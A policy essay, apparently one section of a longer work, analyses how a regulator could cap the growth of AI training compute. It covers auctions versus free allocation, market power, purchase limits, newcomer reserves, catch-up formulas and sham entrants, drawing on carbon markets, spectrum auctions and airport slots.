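In phases 1 and 2, European power companies charged customers for allowances they had received free. This was normal, because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the chance to sell it and so treats it as a cost. At €20 a tonne, that cost is about €17 per megawatt-hour for a typical coal plant and €9.60 for an efficient gas plant.

*CO2 Cost Pass Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) compared German and Dutch electricity prices in 2005 with the cost of fuel and allowances. It concluded that power companies passed on 60–100% of the carbon cost. The result is uncertain because gas prices rose in the same year, which pushed one estimate for Germany to an implausible 117%. The paper's model of four countries put the windfall from free allowances at €5.3–7.7 billion a year, assuming an allowance price of €20 a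 tonne.

Other estimates are also large, though campaign groups commissioned them. China Dialogue reported a forecast made for WWF that power companies in five countries would gain €23–71 billion over a five-year phase. Carbon Market Watch's *Europe’s industry polluters make €50 billion in carbon market windfall profits* (2021) estimates gains of up to €50 billion for heavy industry in 19 countries from 2008 to 2019. That figure includes cement makers, although their executives denied passing on the carbon price.

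The windfalls led the EU to make power companies buy their allowances from 2013, with some exceptions. The consultancy CE Delft (2021) points out that the European Commission treated heavy industry differently because it believed these companies could not pass on the cost, without studying whether they had also made windfall profits.

Some firms can still gain from a cap when allowances are auctioned. In the competitive version of the model by Sijm and colleagues, power companies' profits would have risen by €1.7–5.9 billion even if they had bought all their allowances, because nuclear and other low-carbon plants also sold at the higher electricity price. Similarly, an AI developer that needs little compute to build a good model could benefit if the cap kept its rivals' models scarce and expensive.

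The comparison with electricity is imperfect because the price of training allowances would not directly raise the cost of each answer a developer sells. But free allowances would still be worth billions to the developers that had used the most training compute.

### When one buyer can move the price

Montgomery's result assumes that no firm is large enough to influence the price. With three developers, that is clearly false. Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, a paper that a journal published in 1984, studied a market with one large firm and many small ones. The derivation in his doctoral thesis, Hahn (1981), comes down to this:

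V − P = (Q − Q₀) / s

V is the value of one more allowance to the large firm and P is the price. Q is the number of allowances the firm ends up with, Q₀ is the number it received at the start, and s is the number by which the other firms' demand falls when the price rises by one unit. V equals P in an efficient market, but here they are equal only if Q equals Q₀, which means the regulator happened to give the firm exactly what it would use.

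A firm that received too many allowances sells too few, to keep the price high. In the grandfathering example, A could refuse to sell for less than $25 million. B would still buy its 20 blocks, but C would buy none and be left with the 2 blocks it received for free. A would make slightly more this way than by selling 38 blocks at $20 million.

A firm that received too few allowances buys too few, to keep the price low. An auction is the extreme case, because every firm starts with none. If A bids for only its first 100 blocks, the price falls from $15 million to $8 million per block. A gives up 62 blocks that were worth no more to it than their price, and saves $700 million on the rest. B ends up with 120 blocks and C with 22, and the auction raises only $1.94 billion.

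For a regulator trying to slow the growth of training, this outcome is less harmful than the one under grandfathering. The pool is the same size, A's rivals get more of it, and the main loser is the treasury.

The outcome is harder to predict with several large bidders. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, surveyed the models and found none entirely satisfactory, partly because the same market can settle in several different ways. He also warns that the price in a uniform-price auction can fall far below the competitive level even with many bidders. Three bidders could push it down very easily. If A, B and C bid for exactly 162, 60 and 20 blocks, no bids lose and each developer pays only the minimum. The regulator therefore needs to set a meaningful minimum price and use sealed bids, so that developers can't respond to one another during the sale.

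Montero has his own remedy, which gives each bidder a rebate so that honest bidding becomes its best strategy. After the rebate, each bidder pays only for what its purchase costs the others. If A takes 162 blocks, for example, B loses 60 blocks that it values at $12 million and C loses 20 that it values at $8 million. A pays $880 million in total. Leaving the minimum price aside, the three would pay:

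| Developer | Blocks | Total payment | Payment per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 162 | $880 million | $5.4 million |
| B | 60 | $740 million | $12.3 million |
| C | 20 | $300 million | $15 million |

The rebate produces honest bids, but it gives the largest developer by far the lowest price. It also raises about as little money as the auction in which A held back its bids. Montero's own application to water pollution in a Chilean river shows the same pattern, with a rebate of $38 for the smallest polluter and almost $578,000 for a large paper mill. That may be acceptable when the aim is to reduce pollution at the lowest cost, but it is a poor choice for a compute regulator worried about entrenchment.

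### Buying allowances to keep rivals out

A company may also want allowances because its competitors need them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2013) described this problem when it advised the Federal Communications Commission on selling radio spectrum to mobile phone companies. It distinguished the "use value" of spectrum from its "foreclosure value", which is what a company gains by keeping a rival from improving its service. An auction normally gives a license to the company that can do the most with it. But an established company that adds foreclosure value to its bid can win a license that a rival would use better, and may even leave it idle.

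A large developer might be able to afford to shut its rivals out of a compute auction. To shut out B and C, A has to bid just above $25 million for each of the 242 blocks. It pays $6.05 billion for allowances that are worth $4.71 billion to it in use. This leaves A $2.84 billion worse off than if it had bid honestly, which is about sixteen days of Anthropic's revenue. The strategy makes sense only if a year without competition is worth more than $2.84 billion to A. Under a pool cap that covers experiments as well as large runs, B and C could not legally train anything during that year. With Montero's rebate, shutting them out would cost A only $1.12 billion.

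The phone companies disputed the Department's argument. In Next TV's *AT&T Accuses DOJ of Advising FCC to Rig Spectrum Auctions*, an AT&T executive called the idea of hoarding "nonsense" and said that Sprint and T-Mobile had rich parent companies and could bid if they wanted. That is a fair point about T-Mobile, but it would be less convincing about C, or about any newcomer bidding against a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

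Pollution markets offer little evidence about market power. In the American sulfur market, four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995–1999, but Montero reports that two studies found no sign of market power. The record in California is less clear, because some power companies there appear to have used high prices for nitrogen oxide permits to justify charging more for electricity in 2000 and 2001. Montero also doubts that economists can say in general how a firm with power in both the permit market and its product market will trade, because several effects work in opposite directions.

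But a compute auction would be more exposed than any of these markets. It would have fewer bidders, and they compete directly with one another. A power company that lacks permits can install a filter or change its fuel, while a developer without training allowances can only make better use of the models it has.

### Purchase limits and reserved blocks

The obvious protection is to limit how much one bidder can buy. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States, sells its allowances in quarterly sealed-bid auctions at a uniform price. A bidder and its affiliates can together buy at most 25% of the allowances in any one auction.

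A compute regulator could not copy that number, because three bidders with a limit of 25% can buy at most 75% of the pool. Using the same bids as before, the results are:

| Purchase limit | A | B | C | Unsold | Price per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 60 | 20 | 0 | $15 million |
| 50% of the pool | 121 | 101 | 20 | 0 | $12 million |
| 25% of the pool | 60 | 60 | 40 | 82 | Minimum |

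With a 25% limit, a third of the pool goes unsold and A can't repeat its last run. With a 50% limit, A can train a model 21% larger than its last, but can't shut out both rivals however much it bids. A limit of about half therefore seems reasonable for an industry of three, and the regulator could lower it as more developers qualify. The regulator has to count purchases by A's affiliates, and by any company buying on A's behalf, toward A's limit, and apply the same limit to allowances A later acquires from others.

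The regulator can also reserve some blocks for small developers. Canada did this in its 2008 spectrum auction, when Rogers, Bell and Telus had nearly all the country's mobile customers. The government set aside 40 of the 105 megahertz it auctioned for newcomers, who could not transfer those licenses to the big three for five years. The auction raised about C$4.3 billion, and several new companies started service.

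The long-term results were mixed. One newcomer, Mobilicity, sought protection from its creditors in 2013, and Rogers bought it two years later. The cable company Shaw never built a network with its reserved licenses and also sold them to Rogers. Another newcomer, Wind Mobile, survived under new owners and a new name, and now belongs to Videotron, a cable company that had bought reserved licenses in the same auction. The set-aside brought in competitors, but cheap spectrum was not enough to keep most of them independent.

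Suppose the compute regulator reserves 24 blocks, a tenth of the pool, for developers whose largest run is below 1e26 FLOP. If C is the only one that qualifies, it buys all 24 at the minimum price of $5 million each. In the open auction it paid $15 million each for 20 blocks, so the treasury loses $240 million. A company that doesn't intend to train anything could make the same $240 million by buying the reserved blocks and reselling them to A, so the regulator should forbid their transfer to large developers. This ban would be easier to enforce than Canada's, which owners could wait out, because the allowances expire after a year.

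### Resale, saving and hoarding

Ordinary allowances should be transferable. A developer can't know exactly how much compute its experiments will take, and a ban on resale would leave some developers with blocks they can't use and others unable to finish a model. But private sales would let one developer buy up another's blocks after the auction. An exchange where every qualified developer can see the price and bid would make this harder.

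Banking, which means saving allowances for a later year, is more dangerous. Most pollution markets allow it, and Bornstein and Bedi would allow it for AI. Saving allowances early helps the climate because plants cut emissions sooner, but a growth cap is meant to prevent jumps. If developers saved the whole first pool and used it with the second, they would do 7.26e27 FLOP of training in one year, six times the total before the auction. Banking would also let developers hoard allowances to keep rivals from using them. Montero describes a model in which a firm that starts with all the saved permits raises the initial price by 55% and delays their use. An auction avoids giving anyone such a stock, but a rich bidder could build one. The regulator could let developers carry over perhaps a tenth of their allowances for a few months, to cover runs that finish late, and cancel any other unused allowances.

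A developer can still hoard allowances during the year before they expire. Hahn and Stavins cite research showing that a dominant firm may hold more permits than it needs and never use them. A regulator concerned only with the speed of AI progress might welcome this, since every idle block means less training. For the same reason, it might let safety organizations buy allowances and retire them, as environmental groups did in the sulfur market. But hoarding by a developer also weakens its competitors. To limit this, the regulator could require each company to offer its unused blocks for sale by, say, September, for no more than the company paid.

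### Bidders with more cash

Even if no bidder schemes, an auction favors developers with money. At $15 million a block, allowances add about 80% to the cost of computing. C would pay $300 million for its 20 blocks, plus $370 million for the chips. A bank may not lend that much to a company without a successful product, however good its plans. Hahn and Stavins note that a firm that receives free permits can sell some to raise cash, so the first allocation affects which cash-poor firms enter or leave a market. The independence property therefore fails in this case too.

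Letting small bidders pay later might help, but it went badly in 1996, when the U.S. government reserved a set of wireless licenses for small companies and let them pay in installments. The largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion, could not pay and went bankrupt. Much of its spectrum stayed idle for years during the court case. A compute regulator could safely collect part of the price when a training run starts, because a developer that didn't pay would lose the right to train.

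Cash would matter less in an auction than past compute use does under grandfathering, because C can raise money from investors but can't change how much compute it used for training last year.

### What to do with the money

Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors and evaluation in countries that lack them, which would also make it easier to extend the cap abroad. Plan A would pay the revenue to the public as a Citizen's Dividend. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, the dividend reaches $45,000 in 2032, when the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. At today's scale, the $3.63 billion from the worked auction would give each American only about $11, but it would fund a great deal of auditing.

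*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares the Plan A scheme to a tax on computing power and robots that funds a basic income. Companies would find the scheme harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they have to buy the permits before they build anything. But it would spread only the proceeds, while a small group would still own the machines. An auction of training compute has the same limitation, because A would pay for its lead but still keep it.

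The revenue could also tempt the government to loosen the cap, especially if the legislature depends on the money. In the example, enlarging the pool from 242 to 279 blocks would leave the price at $15 million a block and raise another $555 million. Setting the pool's future size by law and having a body other than the finance ministry run the sale would give some protection.

An auction can also only distribute a total that negotiators have already agreed on, and countries would first have to divide that total among themselves. Plan A limits the growth of robot and compute production to fourfold a year, and according to the review, that limit would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has.

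## Making room for new entrants

Under an own-baseline cap, a developer that has never trained a model has a baseline of zero, so its limit is 2 × 0 = 0 this year and every year after, however much money it raises. A token first run of 1e21 FLOP would cost about $2,000 at the rental price used earlier, but the developer would then need twenty years of doubling to reach A's present record.

A rule based on past use needs an extra provision for newcomers, who have little or no past use to count. The regulator can exempt small runs, set aside a free reserve, let followers grow faster, or let newcomers buy an existing baseline. Common limits do not need such a provision, and neither does an auction if the newcomer can pay.

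### Exempting small runs

The simplest provision is a size below which the cap does not apply:

limit = the larger of the exempt size and g × the developer's own largest run

With g = 2, a newcomer that starts at the exempt size and doubles each year has this path:

| Exempt size (FLOP) | Cost of a first run | Years of doubling to reach A's present record |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | $1.9 million | 10.0 |
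| 1e25 | $18.5 million | 6.6 |
| 1e26 | $185 million | 3.3 |

A fixed exempt size helps later newcomers less. With an exemption of 1e25 FLOP, a developer that arrives when A has reached 8e27 FLOP starts a factor of 800 behind A instead of a factor of 100. Raising the exempt size by g each year would keep the starting gap constant, but it would also exempt increasingly powerful models.

Environmental regulators use such exemptions with good results. According to the European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2020), countries may leave plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year out of the trading system if other measures cover them. Seven countries did so in 2019, and those plants produced only 0.25% of the emissions from power stations and industry. The EU's carbon border charge exempts anyone who imports up to 50 tonnes of goods a year. According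 to the European Commission's *Report on the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025), this exemption is expected to free 90% of companies from the charge, which would still cover 99% of emissions.

These exemptions work because a tonne of CO2 does the same harm whoever emits it, so small emitters matter only through their combined emissions. But a single AI model below the exempt size could be dangerous by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. They think it unlikely that OpenAI's mini models used as much as 1e26 FLOP, and Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than that. An exemption at 1e26 would therefore cover many of the models the cap is meant to slow, and 1e25 looks safer.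 Even that threshold may need to fall as algorithms improve, which would leave newcomers with less room each year.

### A free reserve

A regulator that runs a pool of allowances can hold some back for newcomers. The EU did this for phase 3 of its emissions trading system, setting aside 5% of all allowances. It used 300 million of these to fund low-carbon innovation, which left 480.2 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first status update for New Entrants' Reserve (NER)* (2014), both new plants and existing plants that added capacity could claim them.

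Few plants claimed allowances from the reserve. Carbon Pulse (2016) reported that about 80% of it was still unclaimed at the start of the phase's fourth year, and attributed this to slow growth in European industry. By June 2020 the EU had given or promised 171.1 million allowances to 1,089 plants, 36% of the reserve. At the end of the phase, the EU counted 505 new entrants and 887 significant expansions, in a system of more than 11,000 plants.

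The reserve may have caused very little of this entry, since a company could also open a plant by buying all its allowances. Under a cap without trading, a newcomer could not train at all without an allocation.

The EU also took free allowances away from plants that closed or cut production. By June 2020 it had removed about 570 million allowances from the amounts it first approved, more than three times what it had promised newcomers and expanding plants from the reserve. It put these allowances into a separate store used to balance supply and demand across the market, rather than giving them to newcomers. Phase 4 began with a new reserve for newcomers of 331.3 million allowances, partly from unclaimed phase 3 allowances. This reserve also covers changes in output at existing plants.

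A compute reserve would probably have the opposite problem of too many claims. If the regulator set aside 5% of the 242 blocks in the auction example, it would have 12 blocks, enough for one newcomer to do a run of 1.2e26 FLOP or for twelve to do runs the size of C's. Under *The Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Scheme Order 2020* (2020), the UK's reserve holds 30,249,066 emissions allowances, and the authorities hand them out largely in chronological order until none are left. In a fast-growing industry, that approach would reward whoever filed first. A limit per newcomer would spread the blocks more widely, but if it were too low, no newcomer could train a useful model.

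The EU's rule that established plants can draw on the reserve when they expand is also a poor fit for AI, because A expands every year and could take the whole reserve. The regulator should restrict the reserve to developers below a set size and forbid resale, as Canada did for a time with its reserved radio spectrum.

### Airport slots

Europe's crowded airports allocate slots under a rule that favors newcomers more strongly. A slot is permission to land or take off at a particular time. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2011), an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps it for the next equivalent season. Unused, returned and newly created slots go into a pool. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* gives newcomers first claim on half the pool, unless they ask for less.

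An airline typically counts as a newcomer if it would have fewer than five slots at an airport on a given day, including the one it is requesting. Four slots allow two landings and two departures.

The rule has produced little lasting competition. ACI EUROPE's *Practices and Recommendations related to New Entrants* (2021), a paper from the airports' trade association, cites a consultancy's finding that at most European airports newcomers received less than half the pool under the rule. At the busiest airports the pool was nearly empty, and the few slots in it were often at unpopular times. Where slots were plentiful, airlines often did not claim newcomer status, apparently because they could not then transfer the slots for two years. Airlines also used newcomers' slots less than other slots and often returned them within a few seasons.

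Another restriction excluded airlines with more than 5% of an airport's slots. An airline with 6% could get no further help under the rule even if its main rival held more than half. As a result, many airports had one or a few dominant airlines and a large number of very small ones. Low-cost airlines such as easyJet and Ryanair grew rapidly, but ACI EUROPE credits this mostly to their use of secondary airports and to slots they bought from other airlines.

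In a 2010 consultation, airlines told the Commission they were broadly satisfied with the system, while airports were more likely to want changes. ACI EUROPE's criticism therefore comes from an interested party, but the low take-up is hard to dispute.

A compute regulator could easily repeat the mistake. If firms A, B and C kept 98% of a pool through past use and newcomers got first claim on half the rest, newcomers together could receive only 1% of the pool. A rule that stops helping a newcomer while it is still small also gives it no way to become a serious rival.

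### A faster growth rate for followers

Instead of a reserve, the regulator could let followers grow faster than the leader. Suppose any developer whose largest run is less than half the industry's largest may grow fivefold a year, while everyone else may only double. A developer at 49% of A's record could then train a model 2.45 times the size of that record, although A itself could only reach twice the record. A developer at 51% could reach only 1.02 times the record. Developers would therefore keep their runs just below the 50% threshold, much as cement makers kept their output just above the threshold they faced.

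A small change removes the line:

limit = the smaller of 5 × the developer's own largest run and 2 × the largest run by anyone

This rule gives A a limit of 2e27 FLOP next year, B 1e27 and C 5e25. If all three train to their limits, B has the same limit as A in the second year, and C is within 3% of A after five years. If C doubled its largest run before the cap starts, it would reach that point about five months sooner. A newcomer with no previous training run would still have a limit of zero, so the regulator would also have to exempt runs below a certain size.

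### A catch-up formula

A smoother version blends the developer's own largest run with the largest run by anyone:

limit = g × (own largest run)^(1−w) × (largest run by anyone)^w

The second and third factors together are a weighted geometric mean, with weight w between 0 and 1. The formula gives an own-baseline cap at w = 0 and a shared-frontier cap at w = 1.

A's own run is the industry's largest, so A's limit is simply g times its record. Dividing that by a follower's limit shows what happens to the gap between them. If the follower's largest run is r times smaller than A's and both train to their limits, the gap next year is:

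r^(1−w)

At equal weights, w = 1/2, the gap shrinks to its square root each year. B's gap falls from 5 to 2.2 and C's from 100 to 10. With g = 2, the largest runs are:

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (FLOP) | 1e27 | 2e27 | 4e27 | 8e27 |
| B (FLOP) | 2e26 | 8.9e26 | 2.7e27 | 6.5e27 |
| C (FLOP) | 1e25 | 2e26 | 1.3e27 | 4.5e27 |
| B's gap to A | 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
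| C's gap to A | 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary average would let followers catch up much faster than the geometric mean does. The average of C's run and A's is about 5e26 FLOP, so C could train with 1e27 FLOP next year, a hundredfold increase instead of a twentyfold one.

A starting size of zero would still make the product zero, so the regulator has to assign a newcomer a positive one. If the assigned size is 1e25, the newcomer has the same limit as C, 2e26. If the assigned size is ten times smaller, the limit is about three times smaller, 6.3e25. Mistakes in setting the starting size therefore matter less than they would under an own-baseline cap.

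#### Choosing the weight

If a follower multiplies its largest run by k before the cap starts, its limit is k^(1−w) times higher in the first year. The advantage then shrinks along with the gap, and in year t it is:

k^((1−w)^t)

The table shows what different weights mean at g = 2. The head start is what a follower gains by doubling its largest run.

| Weight on the frontier (w) | C's permitted jump in year 1 | Years until C's gap is below 2 | Head start in year 1 | Head start in year 3 |
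|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2-fold | Never | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1/4 | 6-fold | 7 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 1/2 | 20-fold | 3 | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 3/4 | 63-fold | 2 | 3 months | Less than a week |
| 1 | 200-fold | 1 | None | None |

A regulator that wants to keep entry slow has to put more weight on each developer's own record, which gives developers more reason to inflate it. Reducing that weight would discourage inflation but allow faster entry and larger jumps in training compute.

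A can inflate the baseline whatever the weights are. If it doubles its record, its own limit doubles permanently. At equal weights, B's and C's limits also rise by 41% in the first year and eventually almost double. A's gain relative to B and C fades, but the whole industry moves faster, so the rule still needs an early baseline date.

The formula penalizes developers that pause less than an own-baseline cap does. If B trains nothing for two years while A continues, B's limit in the third year is 1.8e27 FLOP at equal weights, compared with 4e26 under an own-baseline cap. B's limit would have been 6.5e27 without the pause, but B makes up most of the loss over the following few years.

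### Buying and merging baselines

Airlines that could not get slots from the pool have bought them from competitors. In 2008 Continental Airlines paid $209 million for four daily pairs of slots at London Heathrow, according to the Commission's impact assessment. The original holders had received such slots free. A market in compute baselines would also let newcomers in, but they would have to pay the incumbents.

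Under a run cap, the regulator has to stop merging companies from adding their baselines together. Otherwise ten developers whose largest runs each used 1e26 FLOP could merge and claim a baseline of 1e27. The merged company should keep only the largest of the ten baselines. When a company splits, only one successor should inherit its baseline, because letting two inherit it would turn one large developer into two. Under a pool of allowances, merging companies can safely add their allowances together, since the total stays the same.

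Even with these rules, C could buy B and raise its own baseline twentyfold. Under an own-baseline cap, that increase would be worth 4.3 years of growth. Under the catch-up formula at equal weights, it would be worth about 2.2 years of growth in the first year and about half a year of growth in the third. The formula therefore makes old runs less attractive to buy.

A firm can gain a baseline more cheaply through a joint venture. Suppose B and C together train a model with 4e26 FLOP, B's limit, and C supplies 5% of the compute. If the regulator credits both with the full run, C's record rises fortyfold. The regulator should credit C only with the 2e25 FLOP it supplied. The full run should still count against B's limit, because otherwise B could escape its cap by taking a small partner.

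### Sham entrants

A large company may set up a subsidiary and present it as a newcomer. Airline groups have done this to get airport slots, because the slot rule treated every holder of an operating license as a separate airline. A group's smaller members could qualify as newcomers even if their sister companies held many slots, and could transfer their new slots after two years. In 2021 the Council of the EU adopted temporary rules that excluded from newcomer status any airline whose corporate group held more than 10% of an airport's slots on the day in question.

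Whether A could gain from setting up a sham newcomer depends on the type of compute cap. Under a run cap that covers every developer, A would gain nothing, because it can already train as many models as it likes up to a higher limit than the newcomer's. With a reserve for new entrants, the subsidiary would receive free allowances that A could not claim. A would gain even more if small companies were exempt from the cap, because the subsidiary could then train a model of any size on A's behalf.

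Ball and Ramakrishnan list several ways American law deals with artificial separations between companies: "veil piercing" (in which courts look past a company's separate legal identity), the combining of related companies in bankruptcy, and tests for common control in labor and banking law. They expect these to work well in AI, because only a few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier and an obvious sham would stand out.

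Ownership alone won't always show whether a newcomer is independent. Company A could hold only a minority stake in one, but supply its chips and take a copy of the finished model. A regulator could count a training run against any company that controls the developer, pays for most of the compute or receives the weights. An independent company started by A's former researchers would still be a real newcomer, even if they took valuable knowledge with them.

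### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier AI rules to companies instead of individual models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. With this approach, the regulator would not have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, and could also supervise matters such as security and the handling of secret algorithms. Start-ups would be exempt until they became large.

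A spending test alone is too loose to determine which companies a growth cap covers. At the rental price used earlier, $1 billion buys about 5.4e26 FLOP, so a company that spent just under $1 billion on one run could exceed Grok 4's training compute and remain exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a test that covers any developer with at least one run above 1e26 FLOP. A growth cap could apply to companies that meet either test, and require other companies to get approval before starting a run above 1e26 FLOP.

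The pacing proposals of 2026 also focus on frontier companies. The AI Futures Project aims its minimums for customer service and safety research at these companies, and Larsen and Dean include an appendix on how to limit the rules to them. Newcomers are therefore free of the rules at first, but what happens when they enter the regulated group matters.

Suppose the cap covers developers whose largest run is within a factor of ten of the industry's largest. C starts outside the cap and grows fivefold a year while A doubles. After two and a half years, the gap between them has fallen from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, and the cap starts to apply to C. Under an own-baseline cap, the gap then stays at 10, so C would have a strong reason to make its last unregulated run as large as possible. Under a shared-frontier cap or the catch-up formula, C could keep closing the gap.

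### Developers abroad

A national cap leaves foreign developers free to grow. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can tolerate this because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could then slow down for a while and still be able to speed up again. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not.

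The lead in capability is much smaller. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. *America First*, a newsletter essay, similarly argues that the Chinese model Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, so slowing American companies would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere too. It also credits Chinese developers with techniques that American companies now use. Nobody has measured either contribution well, and a follower that relied mostly on its own ideas would not slow down much if the leader did.

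A foreign developer that moves into the country needs a baseline. If the regulator credits all its earlier runs, domestic companies will train abroad to raise their own baselines. If it credits none, a very large company could claim help meant for start-ups. The regulator could count all foreign runs when deciding who is a newcomer, but raise a company's limit only for runs that auditors have verified and that complied with the cap.

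It could also require anyone who sells a model in the country to show that its training stayed within the limit, much as the EU charges importers for carbon. This requirement would apply to foreign companies that want American customers, but not to models that anyone can download for free.

A cap that counts cumulative compute would also block honest newcomers from adapting large open-weight models. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 1e26 FLOP and adds 1e23 of its own, the total is far above a newcomer's limit of 1e25, even though the adaptation is minor and cost less than $200,000. The regulator could exempt additions of up to 1% of the original training compute, counting successive additions together so that nobody could build a much larger model in small steps.

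### Fewer firms or more

People disagree about whether a regulator should want newcomers at the frontier at all. Arguments against them include that each extra developer adds accident risk, gives spies another place to steal a model from, and makes more work for the few officials who understand the technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership between governments and companies, led by the United States and its allies, that would leave much less room for rivals.

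On the other hand, a single leading company would have great power over its customers and its regulator. Officials would have no comparable developer against which to check its claims about what is safe or technically possible. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare widely used AI systems to large banks, because one attack or malfunction could spread through the economy. That danger is greater if everyone depends on the same supplier.

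The argument from accident risk is also weaker if some companies are more dangerous than others. A follower with weaker models probably adds less risk than the leader, and companies differ in how careful they are. Over eighteen months, two companies with a monthly risk of 0.4% each have a combined 13% chance of causing a disaster, less than the 17% for one company at 1% a month. An own-baseline cap would keep a careless company in front if it had the largest past run. A regulator could instead let a follower catch up only after it had passed outside safety tests and secured its data centers, and require the same of the leader before its next larger run.
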